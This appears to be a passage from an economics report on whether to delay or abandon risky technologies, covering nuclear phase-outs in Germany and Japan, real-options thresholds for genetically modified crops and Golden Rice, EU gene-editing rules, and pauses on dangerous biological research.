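Around 2000, Germany agreed to close all its reactors by 2022. A later government extended the newest ones into the 2030s, but within months of Fukushima it closed eight of the 17 reactors and restored the 2022 deadline. The closures reduced the risk of an accident, but Fukushima had revealed nothing specific about German reactors. In the constant-rate calculation above, the accident raised the estimated risk by only about 8 percent, which does not easily explain why the government switched from extending reactors' lives to closing some immediately.

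Jarvis and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the phase-out. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They then simulated March 2011 to the end of 2017 with and without the closed reactors.

The phase-out removed 53 million MWh of nuclear output a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 million, net imports 10.2 million, gas 8.3 million and lignite, a dirtier kind of coal, 6.1 million. The 2020 paper estimated the net cost at $12.2 billion a year. Of this, $8.7 billion came from about 1,100 more air pollution deaths a year, $1.8 billion from climate damage and $1.6 billion from higher operating costs. Lower accident and waste risks saved only $0.2 billion.

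The number of deaths is uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues based the figure of 1,100 on power plants' reported emissions. When they used measurements from pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, they got 493. Neither figure includes deaths in neighbouring countries that burned more fuel to export electricity to Germany. The cost also depends on the value of a statistical life, which Jarvis and colleagues set at $7.9 million. Lowering it to $3 million reduces the total to $6.4 billion a year.

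In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues estimate the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. This later range is better because it draws on data up to 2019, and because Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the main findings hold even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

The 2020 paper also calculates how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year for 21 years, the phase-out costs about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the damage from Fukushima is about $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany over those years would have to be 33 percent. The published cost estimates lower this break-even chance to roughly 10 to 25 percent. The lost output is equivalent to about seven reactors running for 21 years, which would have about a 2 percent chance of an accident at the historical rate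 of one top-level accident in 7,250 reactor-years.

The expected costs of abandoning nuclear power are therefore at least five times the expected benefits, even if accidents are far more frequent than engineers estimate. A planner sufficiently averse to a national disaster could still choose to abandon it. Jarvis and colleagues accept this possibility but consider the necessary aversion extreme. They think it more likely that people overestimate a visible danger and underestimate deaths that nobody can trace to a particular power plant. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out.

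von Hirschhausen, Wealer and Zozmann object to comparing two versions of an otherwise unchanged electricity system. In such a static comparison, keeping reactors always reduces emissions, because they displace coal and gas. If closing the reactors leads a country to build more renewables, emissions may fall without them. Jarvis and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper by assuming that the phase-out caused enough investment to add 30 million MWh of renewable output a year by 2020. The annual cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion.

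The disagreement is about whether the phase-out made Germany's investment in wind and solar plants politically possible. If it did, part of the benefit of those plants can be attributed to the phase-out. But if Germany would have built the same plants anyway, none of it can, because they could have replaced coal while the reactors kept running. Hourly production data can't settle this, because they don't show which laws the government would have passed if the reactors had stayed open.

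Estimates of the deaths and emissions caused by the whole phase-out vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of carbon dioxide to it. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, gives 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons. WePlanet assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output until 2023, while in the 2020 study by Jarvis and colleagues coal replaced about 65 percent. Anyone appraising a phase-out should therefore first check which plants ran more after the reactors closed.

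### Japan's shutdown

Japan stopped its remaining reactors after Fukushima and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that the higher prices led people to use less energy and increased deaths in very cold weather.

The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of their study, compares these deaths with those from the accident. No deaths had yet been directly attributed to radiation, but it was projected to cause 130 eventually. The evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 more, bringing the accident's total to 1,362. If the study's results hold for the whole country, higher prices probably caused more deaths than the accident within four years.

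That extrapolation is the weakest step, because prices may have a different effect outside the places studied. However, the comparison counts only deaths caused by higher prices, so any deaths from additional air pollution would add to the total.

The comparison also doesn't quite fit the decision Japan faced, because closing other reactors could not save anyone who had already died because of Fukushima. It should use the number of people those reactors would have been expected to kill if they had kept running. Japan had about 50 of them, so four more years would have added 200 reactor-years. At one top-level accident in 7,250 reactor-years, the chance of another was about 2.8 percent. Assuming another accident would have killed as many people as Fukushima, the expected toll from keeping the reactors running was about 40 deaths. On these figures the case against a long shutdown is much stronger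 than in the study's comparison, though an accident near a large city could have been far worse.

A short shutdown is easier to defend. Immediately after the accident, regulators had reason to suspect that other plants shared the same weaknesses, and they could use inspections to decide which plants to reopen. The shutdown became harder to justify as it continued, because more people died each winter and each further inspection was less likely to change the decision.

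### Undoing a phase-out

Governments have often reversed decisions to abandon nuclear power, but usually before the reactors closed. Germany's extension, which cancelled the first phase-out, only required owners to keep running existing plants. Deschenes reports that South Korea had put its phase-out on hold by 2022 because of concerns about energy security.

Germany was importing 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and three of its reactors were still running. The government confirmed that it would still close them, and they shut in 2023. For 12 years, closing plants in stages had left Germany the option of keeping some of them, but it did not use this option when conditions changed.

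A closed plant may still have some option value. The Philippines began a nuclear programme in 1973, and a later government discontinued it after protests. Agaton reports that four decades after the programme began, the government was considering whether to rehabilitate the mothballed plant.

The owner of a closed plant can dismantle it or pay to keep it fit to restart. If the plant doesn't deteriorate, upkeep is worthwhile as long as its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of a restart multiplied by the value of the restart. With a 5 percent chance each year and a restart worth $2 billion, the owner should pay up to $100 million a year. In practice, equipment ages and trained staff leave, so a restart is worth less the longer the plant stands idle. A government that closes reactors because of a danger it expects to understand better soon should therefore wait for the new evidence before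 dismantling them.

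## Genetically modified crops: how much irreversible harm to tolerate

Unlike nuclear meltdowns, the worst harms that people fear from genetically modified crops have no record of past cases to count. For example, pollen could carry a crop's new genes into wild relatives, and the hybrids could then invade fields. Nobody knows how likely such harms are or how much damage they would do, while the gains to farmers are much easier to estimate. Some economists have therefore asked how large the irreversible harm would have to be to justify delaying adoption.

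### The investment hurdle

Their answer adapts a rule for business investment from McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) and Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can start a project at any time by paying a fixed cost that it can never recover. The value of the project rises and falls unpredictably. The firm should invest only when

value of the project ≥ cost × b/(b − 1)

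The factor b/(b − 1) is called the hurdle. The number b is always above 1 and depends on the discount rate ρ, the payout δ and the volatility σ. The payout is the yearly income that the firm misses by waiting, as a share of the project's value. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in that value.

b = 1/2 − (ρ − δ)/σ² + √[((ρ − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2ρ/σ²]

Suppose ρ and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent. Then ρ − δ is zero, σ² is 0.04, and b = 0.5 + √(0.25 + 2) = 2. The hurdle is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

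The number b measures how quickly a gain loses value as the firm waits for a higher project value. One euro received when the project first reaches a target value is worth (current value/target value)^b euros today. Suppose the project costs 100 and is now worth 100.

- If the firm waits for a value of 150, it gains 50, which is worth 50 × (100/150)² = 22 today.
- If it waits for 200, it gains 100, which is worth 100 × (100/200)² = 25 today.
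- If it waits for 300, it gains 200, which is worth 200 × (100/300)² = 22 today.

Waiting for 200 is best, as the hurdle implies. The firm demands more than its cost because, by waiting, it can avoid a commitment that it would later regret. Arrow, Fisher and Henry gave this reason in 1974.

### Tolerable irreversible harm

The irreversible harm from releasing a modified crop is a sunk cost. Reversible gains, such as higher yields and cheaper weed control, stop when farmers stop planting the crop, while irreversible gains last. For example, a crop that needs less pesticide prevents some permanent damage to people and wildlife.

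The planner should release the crop when the reversible gain is at least the hurdle times the irreversible harm, after subtracting any irreversible gain from that harm. Rearranging this gives the most harm worth tolerating:

tolerable irreversible harm = reversible gain/hurdle + irreversible gain

If the reversible gain is €100 per hectare a year, the irreversible gain is €5 and the hurdle is 2, the planner should tolerate harm of up to 100/2 + 5 = €55. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the limit would be €105. The reversible gain is divided by the hurdle because it could shrink after release, leaving society with the harm but little of that gain. The table shows how the limit depends on volatility, with ρ and δ still at 4 percent.

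| Volatility | b | Hurdle | Tolerable harm per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.37 | 1.42 | €75 |
| 20 percent | 2 | 2 | €55 |
| 40 percent | 1.37 | 3.73 | €32 |

### Estimates for sugar beet and maize

In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops, a de facto moratorium. In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2002) asked whether the moratorium was right for a sugar beet that tolerates a broad-spectrum weedkiller, which makes weed control cheaper and simpler. They assessed the decision as of 1995, before any EU farmer could have grown the beet.

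They estimated the reversible gain with a model of the sugar market, assuming that farmers would adopt the beet half as fast as American farmers had adopted a similar soybean. The gain averaged €199 per hectare a year, all of which went to farmers because the EU fixed sugar prices. The irreversible gain from using less spray and diesel was only €1.59. They based the hurdle on how much beet growers' profit margins varied from 1973 to 1995.

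| Region | Reversible gain per hectare | Hurdle | Tolerable harm per hectare | Per household | Per beet farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €179 | 1.25 | €145 | €1.09 | €737 |
| Germany | €179 | 1.36 | €134 | €0.75 | €527 |
| United Kingdom | €127 | 1.76 | €74 | €0.24 | €461 |
| Finland | €251 | 3.69 | €69 | €0.46 | €249 |
| EU, average of national hurdles | €199 | 1.67 | €121 | €0.69 | €369 |
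| EU, margins pooled | €199 | 1.04 | €192 | €1.10 | €587 |

Across the EU, the tolerable harm of €121 per hectare comes to €103 million a year. Waiting meant giving up a reversible gain of €169 million a year.

In *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)*, Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen (2007) repeated the exercise for maize that tolerates weedkiller and for Bt maize, which produces a protein that kills insect pests. The largest tolerable harm was €54 million a year, for Bt maize in France. In every country, the tolerable harm was less than €1 per person but much more per farm.

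Farm subsidies can also inflate the gain from Bt maize. The crop would have brought France €62 million a year with EU subsidies but €36 million without them. Taxpayers pay for the subsidies, so the lower figure is a better guide to what society gains.

### What people would pay to avoid the crops

A threshold is useful only if there is something to compare it with. Demont and colleagues tried two comparisons, which pointed in opposite directions.

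In the 2002 paper, they compared the threshold with the value households might place on the harm. They doubted that the average household would accept less than about €1 a year for the biodiversity loss it expected from the beet, since surveys had found people willing to pay relatively large amounts to avoid modified food. On this view, the moratorium was right. Wesseler and colleagues reached a similar view of maize, expecting consumers to value the issue at more than €1 a year, based on a survey in several countries about modified vegetable oil and salmon.

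Demont, Wesseler and Tollens make the second comparison in *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, using the same estimates for beet. The tolerable harm is 76 times the irreversible gain from less spraying and diesel use. They found it hard to believe that a new way of controlling weeds could do 76 times as much lasting damage as it prevented, so on this view the EU should have released the beet.

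Neither comparison shows how much irreversible harm to tolerate. People who would pay to avoid eating modified food may not be thinking about wild plants, and labels would let them avoid it without a ban. The comparison with pesticides is valid only if the two kinds of harm are similar, but a gene that spreads through wild beet could do damage that weedkiller can't. An ecologist's estimate of the cost of controlling invasive hybrids would be more relevant than either comparison.

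The figure per household can also mislead, because 69 cents sounds so trivial that readers may assume the real harm is larger. The whole reversible gain is only about €1.14 per household, and dividing both amounts by the number of households leaves their ratio unchanged. The per-household figure does help show who bears the risk, since a few farmers would receive the gain while everyone would be exposed to the harm.

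### What swings in profit leave out

The last two rows of the beet table differ only in how the analysts combined the margins. When they pooled the countries' margins, good years in one country offset bad years in another, so the total was steadier and the hurdle fell from 1.67 to 1.04. The tolerable harm rose from €121 to €192 per hectare, although there was no new evidence about the danger to wild plants. Finland's tolerable harm is less than half of France's for a similar reason, even though Finnish farmers would gain more.

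The hurdle in these studies measures uncertainty about farm profits, so a planner who follows it waits to see whether the crop will stay profitable. But Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont report in *Did the Economic Conditions for Bt-maize in the EU Improve* that a main argument for the moratorium was the need for more information before release. If a government steadied farm incomes and volatility fell from 20 to 10 percent, the tolerable harm in the first table would rise from €55 to €75, even though the crop would be no safer.

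Price volatility is therefore a poor measure of ignorance about rare disasters. The formula for b assumes that value changes through many small movements, which years of price data can reveal. A disaster that has never happened does not appear in those data. This objection is even stronger for research on dangerous pathogens.

The discount rate is another problem. Demont and colleagues use 10.5 percent, which reflects the risk of farm profits. At that rate, damage in 50 years has about half a percent of the weight of damage today, compared with 22 percent at a rate of 3 percent. Harm from spreading genes may take decades to appear, so this choice removes most of it from the calculation.

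An analyst can still use the threshold to work out what probability of disaster is too high. Discounted at 10.5 percent, €103 million a year forever is worth just under €1 billion today. If the worst outcome would do €100 billion of damage, its expected harm exceeds the threshold once its probability is above about 1 percent. Whether the probability is that high is a much more useful question for biologists to debate than whether the crop is safe.

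The method works best when the gain is measurable and the possible harm is lasting but limited. An analyst has probably misused it if regrouping the price data changes the estimate of tolerable harm, or if they report a threshold without describing any harm that could exceed it.

### Lasting harm from delay

Waiting can also do permanent damage, as in the pollution example in the first section. That example extends Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), which compares the unrecoverable cost to a government of acting with the permanent pollution that results from waiting. Pindyck calls the lasting damage avoided by acting early a "sunk benefit".

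In that example, waiting was better by $87 million when each ton might do $10 or $30 of damage a year. If the possibilities are $0 and $40, the average is the same but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million, because the government would lose more if it paid for the policy and the damage turned out to be mild. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the counterpart of Bernanke's bad news principle.

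Releasing a genetically modified crop risks lasting harm, but holding it back may forgo lasting gains. Demont and colleagues illustrate the effect of such gains with a farmer who must buy a planting machine for €1,600 net to grow a new beet. The beet will bring either €300 or €100 a year forever, with equal odds, and the farmer will learn which after a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, buying now is worth €400 and waiting is worth €636, so the farmer should wait. If buying the machine also brings an irreversible one-off gain of €500, buying now is worth €900 and waiting is worth €864. The farmer should then buy at once, because the gain reduces the loss if the beet brings only €100 a year.

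An effect can also be biologically reversible but economically irreversible. If insects become resistant to Bt maize, they may become vulnerable again some years after farmers stop growing it, but farmers can't recover the harvests lost in the meantime.

### The delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the strongest case of harm from delay. Scientists modified it to contain beta-carotene, a source of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers had a prototype in 1999 and expected commercial varieties by 2002, but no country had approved the rice by 2013.

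Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how many years of healthy life India lost because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. They used a pessimistic forecast in which the rice would save about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, roughly 9 percent of those lost to vitamin A deficiency. The estimated loss was about 1.4 million years with later years discounted at 3 percent, and about 2 million without discounting. About three quarters of the health benefits were irreversible, because they came from preventing deaths and blindness.

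They then asked how much harm the government must have expected for the delay to make sense. Unlike the beet studies, their model includes uncertainty about the harm itself. Let μ be the chance that the fears are justified and λ the yearly chance that conclusive news arrives. Waiting is best if the expected harm is above

net benefit × (ρ + μλ)/(ρ + λ)

Wesseler and Zilberman valued a year of healthy life at $500, which made the net benefit $2.76 billion. With μ at 50 percent, λ at 10 percent and ρ at about 3 percent, the threshold for irreversible harm is 61 percent of the benefit, or $1.7 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $199 million a year. They subtract this harm in full from the value of immediate release, although their model gives an even chance that it is zero. The $1.7 billion is therefore best understood as an average, and the harm if the fears were justified would have to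 be twice as large, about $3.4 billion, to reach the threshold.

The threshold is lower when news is expected sooner. If conclusive evidence took two years on average to arrive instead of ten, an expected harm of $1.5 billion would be enough to justify waiting. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents benefit from raising new concerns just before a decision. The model assumes that news is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long the government has already waited. After ten years without an answer, the expected wait is still ten years. A government that reran the calculation each year with the same inputs would therefore keep waiting until conclusive news came, possibly forever. To avoid this, it should lower the arrival rate λ when promised evidence fails to appear.

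The environmental group Greenpeace disputed the benefits of Golden Rice, arguing that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of it a day to get enough vitamin A, that cheaper remedies existed, and that the project was a way to open markets for other modified crops. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that the 3-kilogram figure assumes children get no vitamin A from anything else, and that supplements and better diets had been available for years without solving the problem. The Institute of Agriculture and Trade Policy argues in *Missing the story on Golden Rice* that the central issue is who controls the technology and decides what farmers can grow. A planner can count a loss of control as a harm, but can't use evidence about nutrition to measure it.

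The estimate of healthy life lost depends heavily on the assumption that the rice was ready in 2002. Breeders produced lines with more beta-carotene after the 1999 prototype, so an early launch would probably have used a variety with less of it. If a suitable variety had been ready only in 2007, the loss up to 2012 would have been about 660,000 years of healthy life, less than half the published figure.

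A government would have had to expect the $199 million of harm only if it was weighing costs and benefits for the whole society. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that officials may have had other motives, such as re-election, in which case the delay reveals little about the harm they expected. The comparison still damages the case for waiting, because nobody has described a harm from Golden Rice worth billions of dollars. In a 2016 follow-up, Wesseler and Zilberman still saw no progress towards its introduction.

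### Europe's new rules for edited crops

Under the EU's moratorium, the European Commission postponed approvals until it had systems to label and trace genetically modified products and rules for growing modified crops alongside others. Wesseler and colleagues called this "a wise decision", because labels compensate people who object to the crops, but they also judged it costly. Over about five years, Spain gained €135 million from growing Bt maize, while France gave up about €310 million by not growing it.

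Breeders have since learned to edit a plant's own genes or add genes from closely related plants. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law on modified organisms covered the new editing methods. The European Commission said that science had outpaced that law, and it proposed separate rules in 2023. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the new regulation on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules continue until then.

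The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the two categories of plants that the regulation creates. Category 1 contains plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. These are exempt from most of the law on modified organisms, although sellers must label the seed and the EU will list the varieties in a public database. Category 2 contains plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment, authorisation and full labelling. Any member country can ban their cultivation.

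Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides can't enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The beet and maize in the studies above have these traits, so even gene-edited versions of them would face the strict rules. The existing versions carry genes from bacteria and remain under the older law.

The EU is adopting category 1 plants after a wait, but its reasoning differs from that of the investment hurdle. If an edited plant could have come from ordinary breeding, releasing it should add little or no irreversible harm, so even a small gain justifies release. The wait ended for this reason, not because the EU had resolved the old doubts about modified beet and maize. It still decides on those crops case by case, and the new regulation sets no level of evidence that would move their traits into the more lightly regulated category.

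The change also removes much of the labelling and tracing that helped make the earlier release acceptable. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, Austria's association of producers of unmodified food, objects in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that most edited products will no longer carry labels or be traceable. This matters for safety as well as consumer choice. The EU keeps emergency powers to act against category 1 plants that prove dangerous, but those powers are harder to use if nobody can tell which foods contain the plants. Poor tracing would also make it harder to connect a health problem with its cause, so wide use would produce less evidence about safety.

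GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that Slovakia and a group of German organic breeders had each filed a court case against the regulation by September 2026. Before the regulation applies, the Commission must write detailed rules for verifying which plants qualify for category 1. The EU can still use the two years before July 2028 to decide how it would trace and withdraw an edited crop that turned out to be harmful.

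## Dangerous biological research: pausing science to delay a catastrophe

Scientists can't withdraw a published discovery the way farmers can stop planting a modified crop. If a discovery lets small groups engineer deadly viruses, the state hazard lasts as long as people know how to use that discovery. Society can avoid the hazard only by acting before the discovery is made, and pausing science is one way to postpone it.

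In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether people would be better off if science stopped for one year and then carried on as before. He weighs the benefit of delaying a catastrophe against the progress lost.

### What a one-year pause gains and loses

In Clancy's baseline, science raises incomes and lengthens lives without creating new dangers, so a pause only does harm. He then adds a "time of perils", which starts in about 15 years. From then on, advanced biology gives each person an extra annual chance h of dying in an engineered pandemic. Pausing science for a year delays the start of this period by a year, but it also leaves later generations slightly poorer and less healthy.

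Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. Without a pause, the child faces one more year of danger and dies in it with probability h. The grandchild would then never be born, so the expected loss is 2h lifetimes. Progress reaches most people so slowly that only the grandchild benefits from the extra year of science. It raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through longer life. The loss equals the gain when

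2h = 0.125% + 0.261%, or h = 0.19% a year

The parent should want a pause only if the danger is greater than this break-even risk. The income figure assumes that a year of life is worth two years of consumption. With Jones's value of six years, the gain from income falls to 0.04 percent, but the break-even risk falls only to 0.15 percent, because most of the benefit comes from longer life.

Clancy's full model covers everyone alive now and in the future. It discounts at 2 percent a year to reflect the chance that advanced AI, a disaster or another upheaval makes past trends a useless guide. He estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person, while an engineered pandemic could cross the world in weeks or months. The danger therefore arrives long before most of the benefits. Even so, a pause removes only one year of danger, while the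 lost progress reduces incomes in every later year. The break-even risk is 0.15 percent a year if the health gains from science continue at their past rate, and 0.13 percent if, more realistically, they shrink over time.

### What the forecasts imply

Clancy takes his estimates of h from the existential risk persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated long-run dangers and then revised their forecasts. Participants estimated, among other things, the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 4 percent among superforecasters and about 10 percent among biosecurity experts. Clancy converts such estimates into a yearly risk of death, allowing for the chance that something else transforms the world first.

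The table shows how much good a dollar spent on science does, as a multiple of the good done by giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Source of the estimate | Extra yearly risk of death, h | Value of science, steady health gains | Value of science, shrinking health gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

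The experts' figure is equivalent to repeating 2021's COVID-19 deaths every two and a half years. A risk that high would remove almost a third of the value of science, but it is less than a third of the break-even risk. If only deaths count, neither group's forecasts justify a general pause.

Clancy finds that the starting date of the dangerous period matters little. If the period would begin next year unless science paused, the break-even risk in the steady version falls from 0.15 to 0.13 percent, and the value of science under the experts' forecasts falls from 239 to 227. The result is much more sensitive to whether a pause can delay the danger. If scientists have already published the crucial discoveries and only better AI is needed to exploit them, a pause would give up progress without preventing any harm.

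A pause could also delay the end of the danger. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic will rise from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent by mid-century, then fall to 0.13 percent. If that fall comes from new vaccines and better detection, pausing all science postpones both the start and the end of the dangerous period without shortening it.

### Counting extinction

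The case for a pause is much stronger if an engineered pandemic could end humanity, because extinction would also prevent anything good that might come later. The experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction in each year of the dangerous period, while the superforecasters' imply a 1 in 625,000 chance.

Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the world's present welfare. In the version with shrinking health gains, his results under the experts' forecasts imply that a year of science is worth 0.0215 years of present welfare, or about eight days. An extra year of danger is then worth accepting only if the future is worth less than 0.0215 × 4,375 = 94 years (Clancy's exact figure is 95).

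| Forecasts | Pause if the future is worth more than, shrinking health gains | Pause if the future is worth more than, steady health gains |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity experts | 95 years | 472 years |
| Superforecasters | 18,967 years | 90,964 years |

With 1 percent growth and a stable population, a future worth 95 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.4 percent, and a future worth 18,967 years corresponds to a rate of 0.05 percent. A planner who discounts at 0.5 percent should therefore want a pause if the experts are right, but not if the superforecasters are.

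Clancy thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right. Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave a much higher chance of disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. The expert estimates also come from only 14 people.

Clancy gives the experts a one in four chance of being right. He puts even odds that the crucial discoveries still lie ahead, and even odds that faster science won't reduce the danger. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 6 percent that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He takes the calculation no further because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. But a 6 percent chance that the experts' extinction risk applies would justify a pause if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This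 threshold ignores any cases in which faster science makes extinction less likely.

These limits should all be about a third higher. Clancy's equation treats the extra year of danger as if it came immediately, although he assumes that the dangerous period starts in 15 years. At 2 percent a year, the chance that the world has changed too much for the calculation to apply reaches 26 percent by then. The correction doesn't settle the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters, whose limits differ by a factor of about 200.

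### Stopping only the dangerous work

A general pause on science is poorly targeted because it would stop cancer research to delay engineered viruses. Clancy recommends separate policies for speeding up science and for reducing its risks, just as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth and subsidise clean energy to protect the climate.

His numbers can also be used to judge whether to halt a single field. Under the experts' forecasts, the break-even risk is about 3.4 times the expected risk, so halting a field is worthwhile if its share of the danger is more than 3.4 times its share of the benefits. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the multiple is about 63. A field that produces 0.1 percent of the benefits and 1 percent of the danger, a ratio of 10, should therefore stop if the experts are right and continue if the superforecasters are. An equally dangerous field with almost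 no benefits should stop in either case. These multiples count only deaths, so including extinction would lower them.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that selective halts could last. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that secrecy about dangerous science lasts perhaps five years. Clancy replies that even a halt of a few years could be valuable if AI soon provides better defences. A halt can also last longer if the dangerous work requires a project that few people want to carry out.

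Scientists and governments have tried selective halts several times.

| Decision | What it covers | Condition for restarting | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment, by voluntary agreement | Hazards better understood, or a way to prevent spread | 7 months for most work |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | US funding for work on certain viruses | A review of risks and a new policy | About 3 years |
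| US order, 2025 | US funding for a wider range of dangerous work | New rules and a review body | Until the rules take effect, with a lasting ban on the most dangerous work |
| Mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | Creating the organism | Convincing evidence of safety | No end date |

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. They feared these experiments might spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer through common bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

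The letter said the work could restart once scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It also called for a programme of research into the hazards and an international meeting early the next year. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium, although many protested.

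The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The participants kept a few of the most dangerous experiments on hold.

The pause produced little evidence about the hazards. According to the statement, scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria would survive outside, and Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that the participants had few data to guide them. But they had found a way to meet the second condition by using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The 1976 US guidelines required some experiments to use strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment.

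Most of the evidence about safety came later, from use under containment. Regulators relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated, and the National Academies reported that most experiments could eventually be done at the lowest level of containment. By 2004, Berg could cite hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. As in Guerreiro and colleagues' model of limited trials, scientists learned by using the technology while limiting the harm an accident could cause.

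The fears turned out to be largely unfounded, but that doesn't make the moratorium a mistake. It delayed part of one field for seven months, when nobody could rule out serious harm. The political dispute lasted much longer. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes about five years of hearings, proposed laws and lawsuits to stop the research after the scientists had agreed to resume.

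### Two American pauses on gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists change pathogens to learn what makes them more infectious or harmful. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that scientists have long defended this work as a way to understand how pathogens evolve and to guide vaccine development. The main fear is that a modified pathogen could escape and start a pandemic.

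In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for such research on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS so that it could assess the risks and benefits. The pause ended in 2017, when officials adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals individually. Reason (2025) notes that fear of a laboratory accident was mainstream before arguments about the origins of COVID-19 polarised the subject. The pause did not settle how dangerous the work was, and the government suspended funding again less than eight years after it ended.

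According to PolicyRisk, President Trump's order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until officials had completed a new policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gives the deadline as 120 days. Officials missed it by almost 11 months, releasing the policy on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

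The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), divides the work into two groups:

- **Dangerous research** loses federal funding. This covers work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. The policy says that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance".
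- **Potentially dangerous research** can receive funding if an independent body finds that it does not belong in the first group. The 2025 suspension continues for this work until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The deadline for the guidance is mid-January 2027, 20 months after the order.

The first group is abandoned, at least with federal money, and the second is delayed. The delay ends when officials meet an administrative condition, which they could do without learning anything about the danger, or fail to do even if new evidence showed that the work was safe. The government must review the policy at least every four years but names no finding that would lead it to lift the ban.

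The policy also replaces a limited list of pathogens with a judgement about possible consequences (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This broader test can catch new dangers that a list would miss, but it can leave researchers unsure what it covers. Work meets the test if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which is not given a number. Researchers who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so some will probably avoid useful projects that might count as dangerous. One expert quoted by Infection Control Today asked what gap in the existing safeguards the new review body would fill.

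The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and extending it to that research would require further legislation. It also exempts most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, although the rules apply once someone proposes to make those agents.

### Mirror-image bacteria

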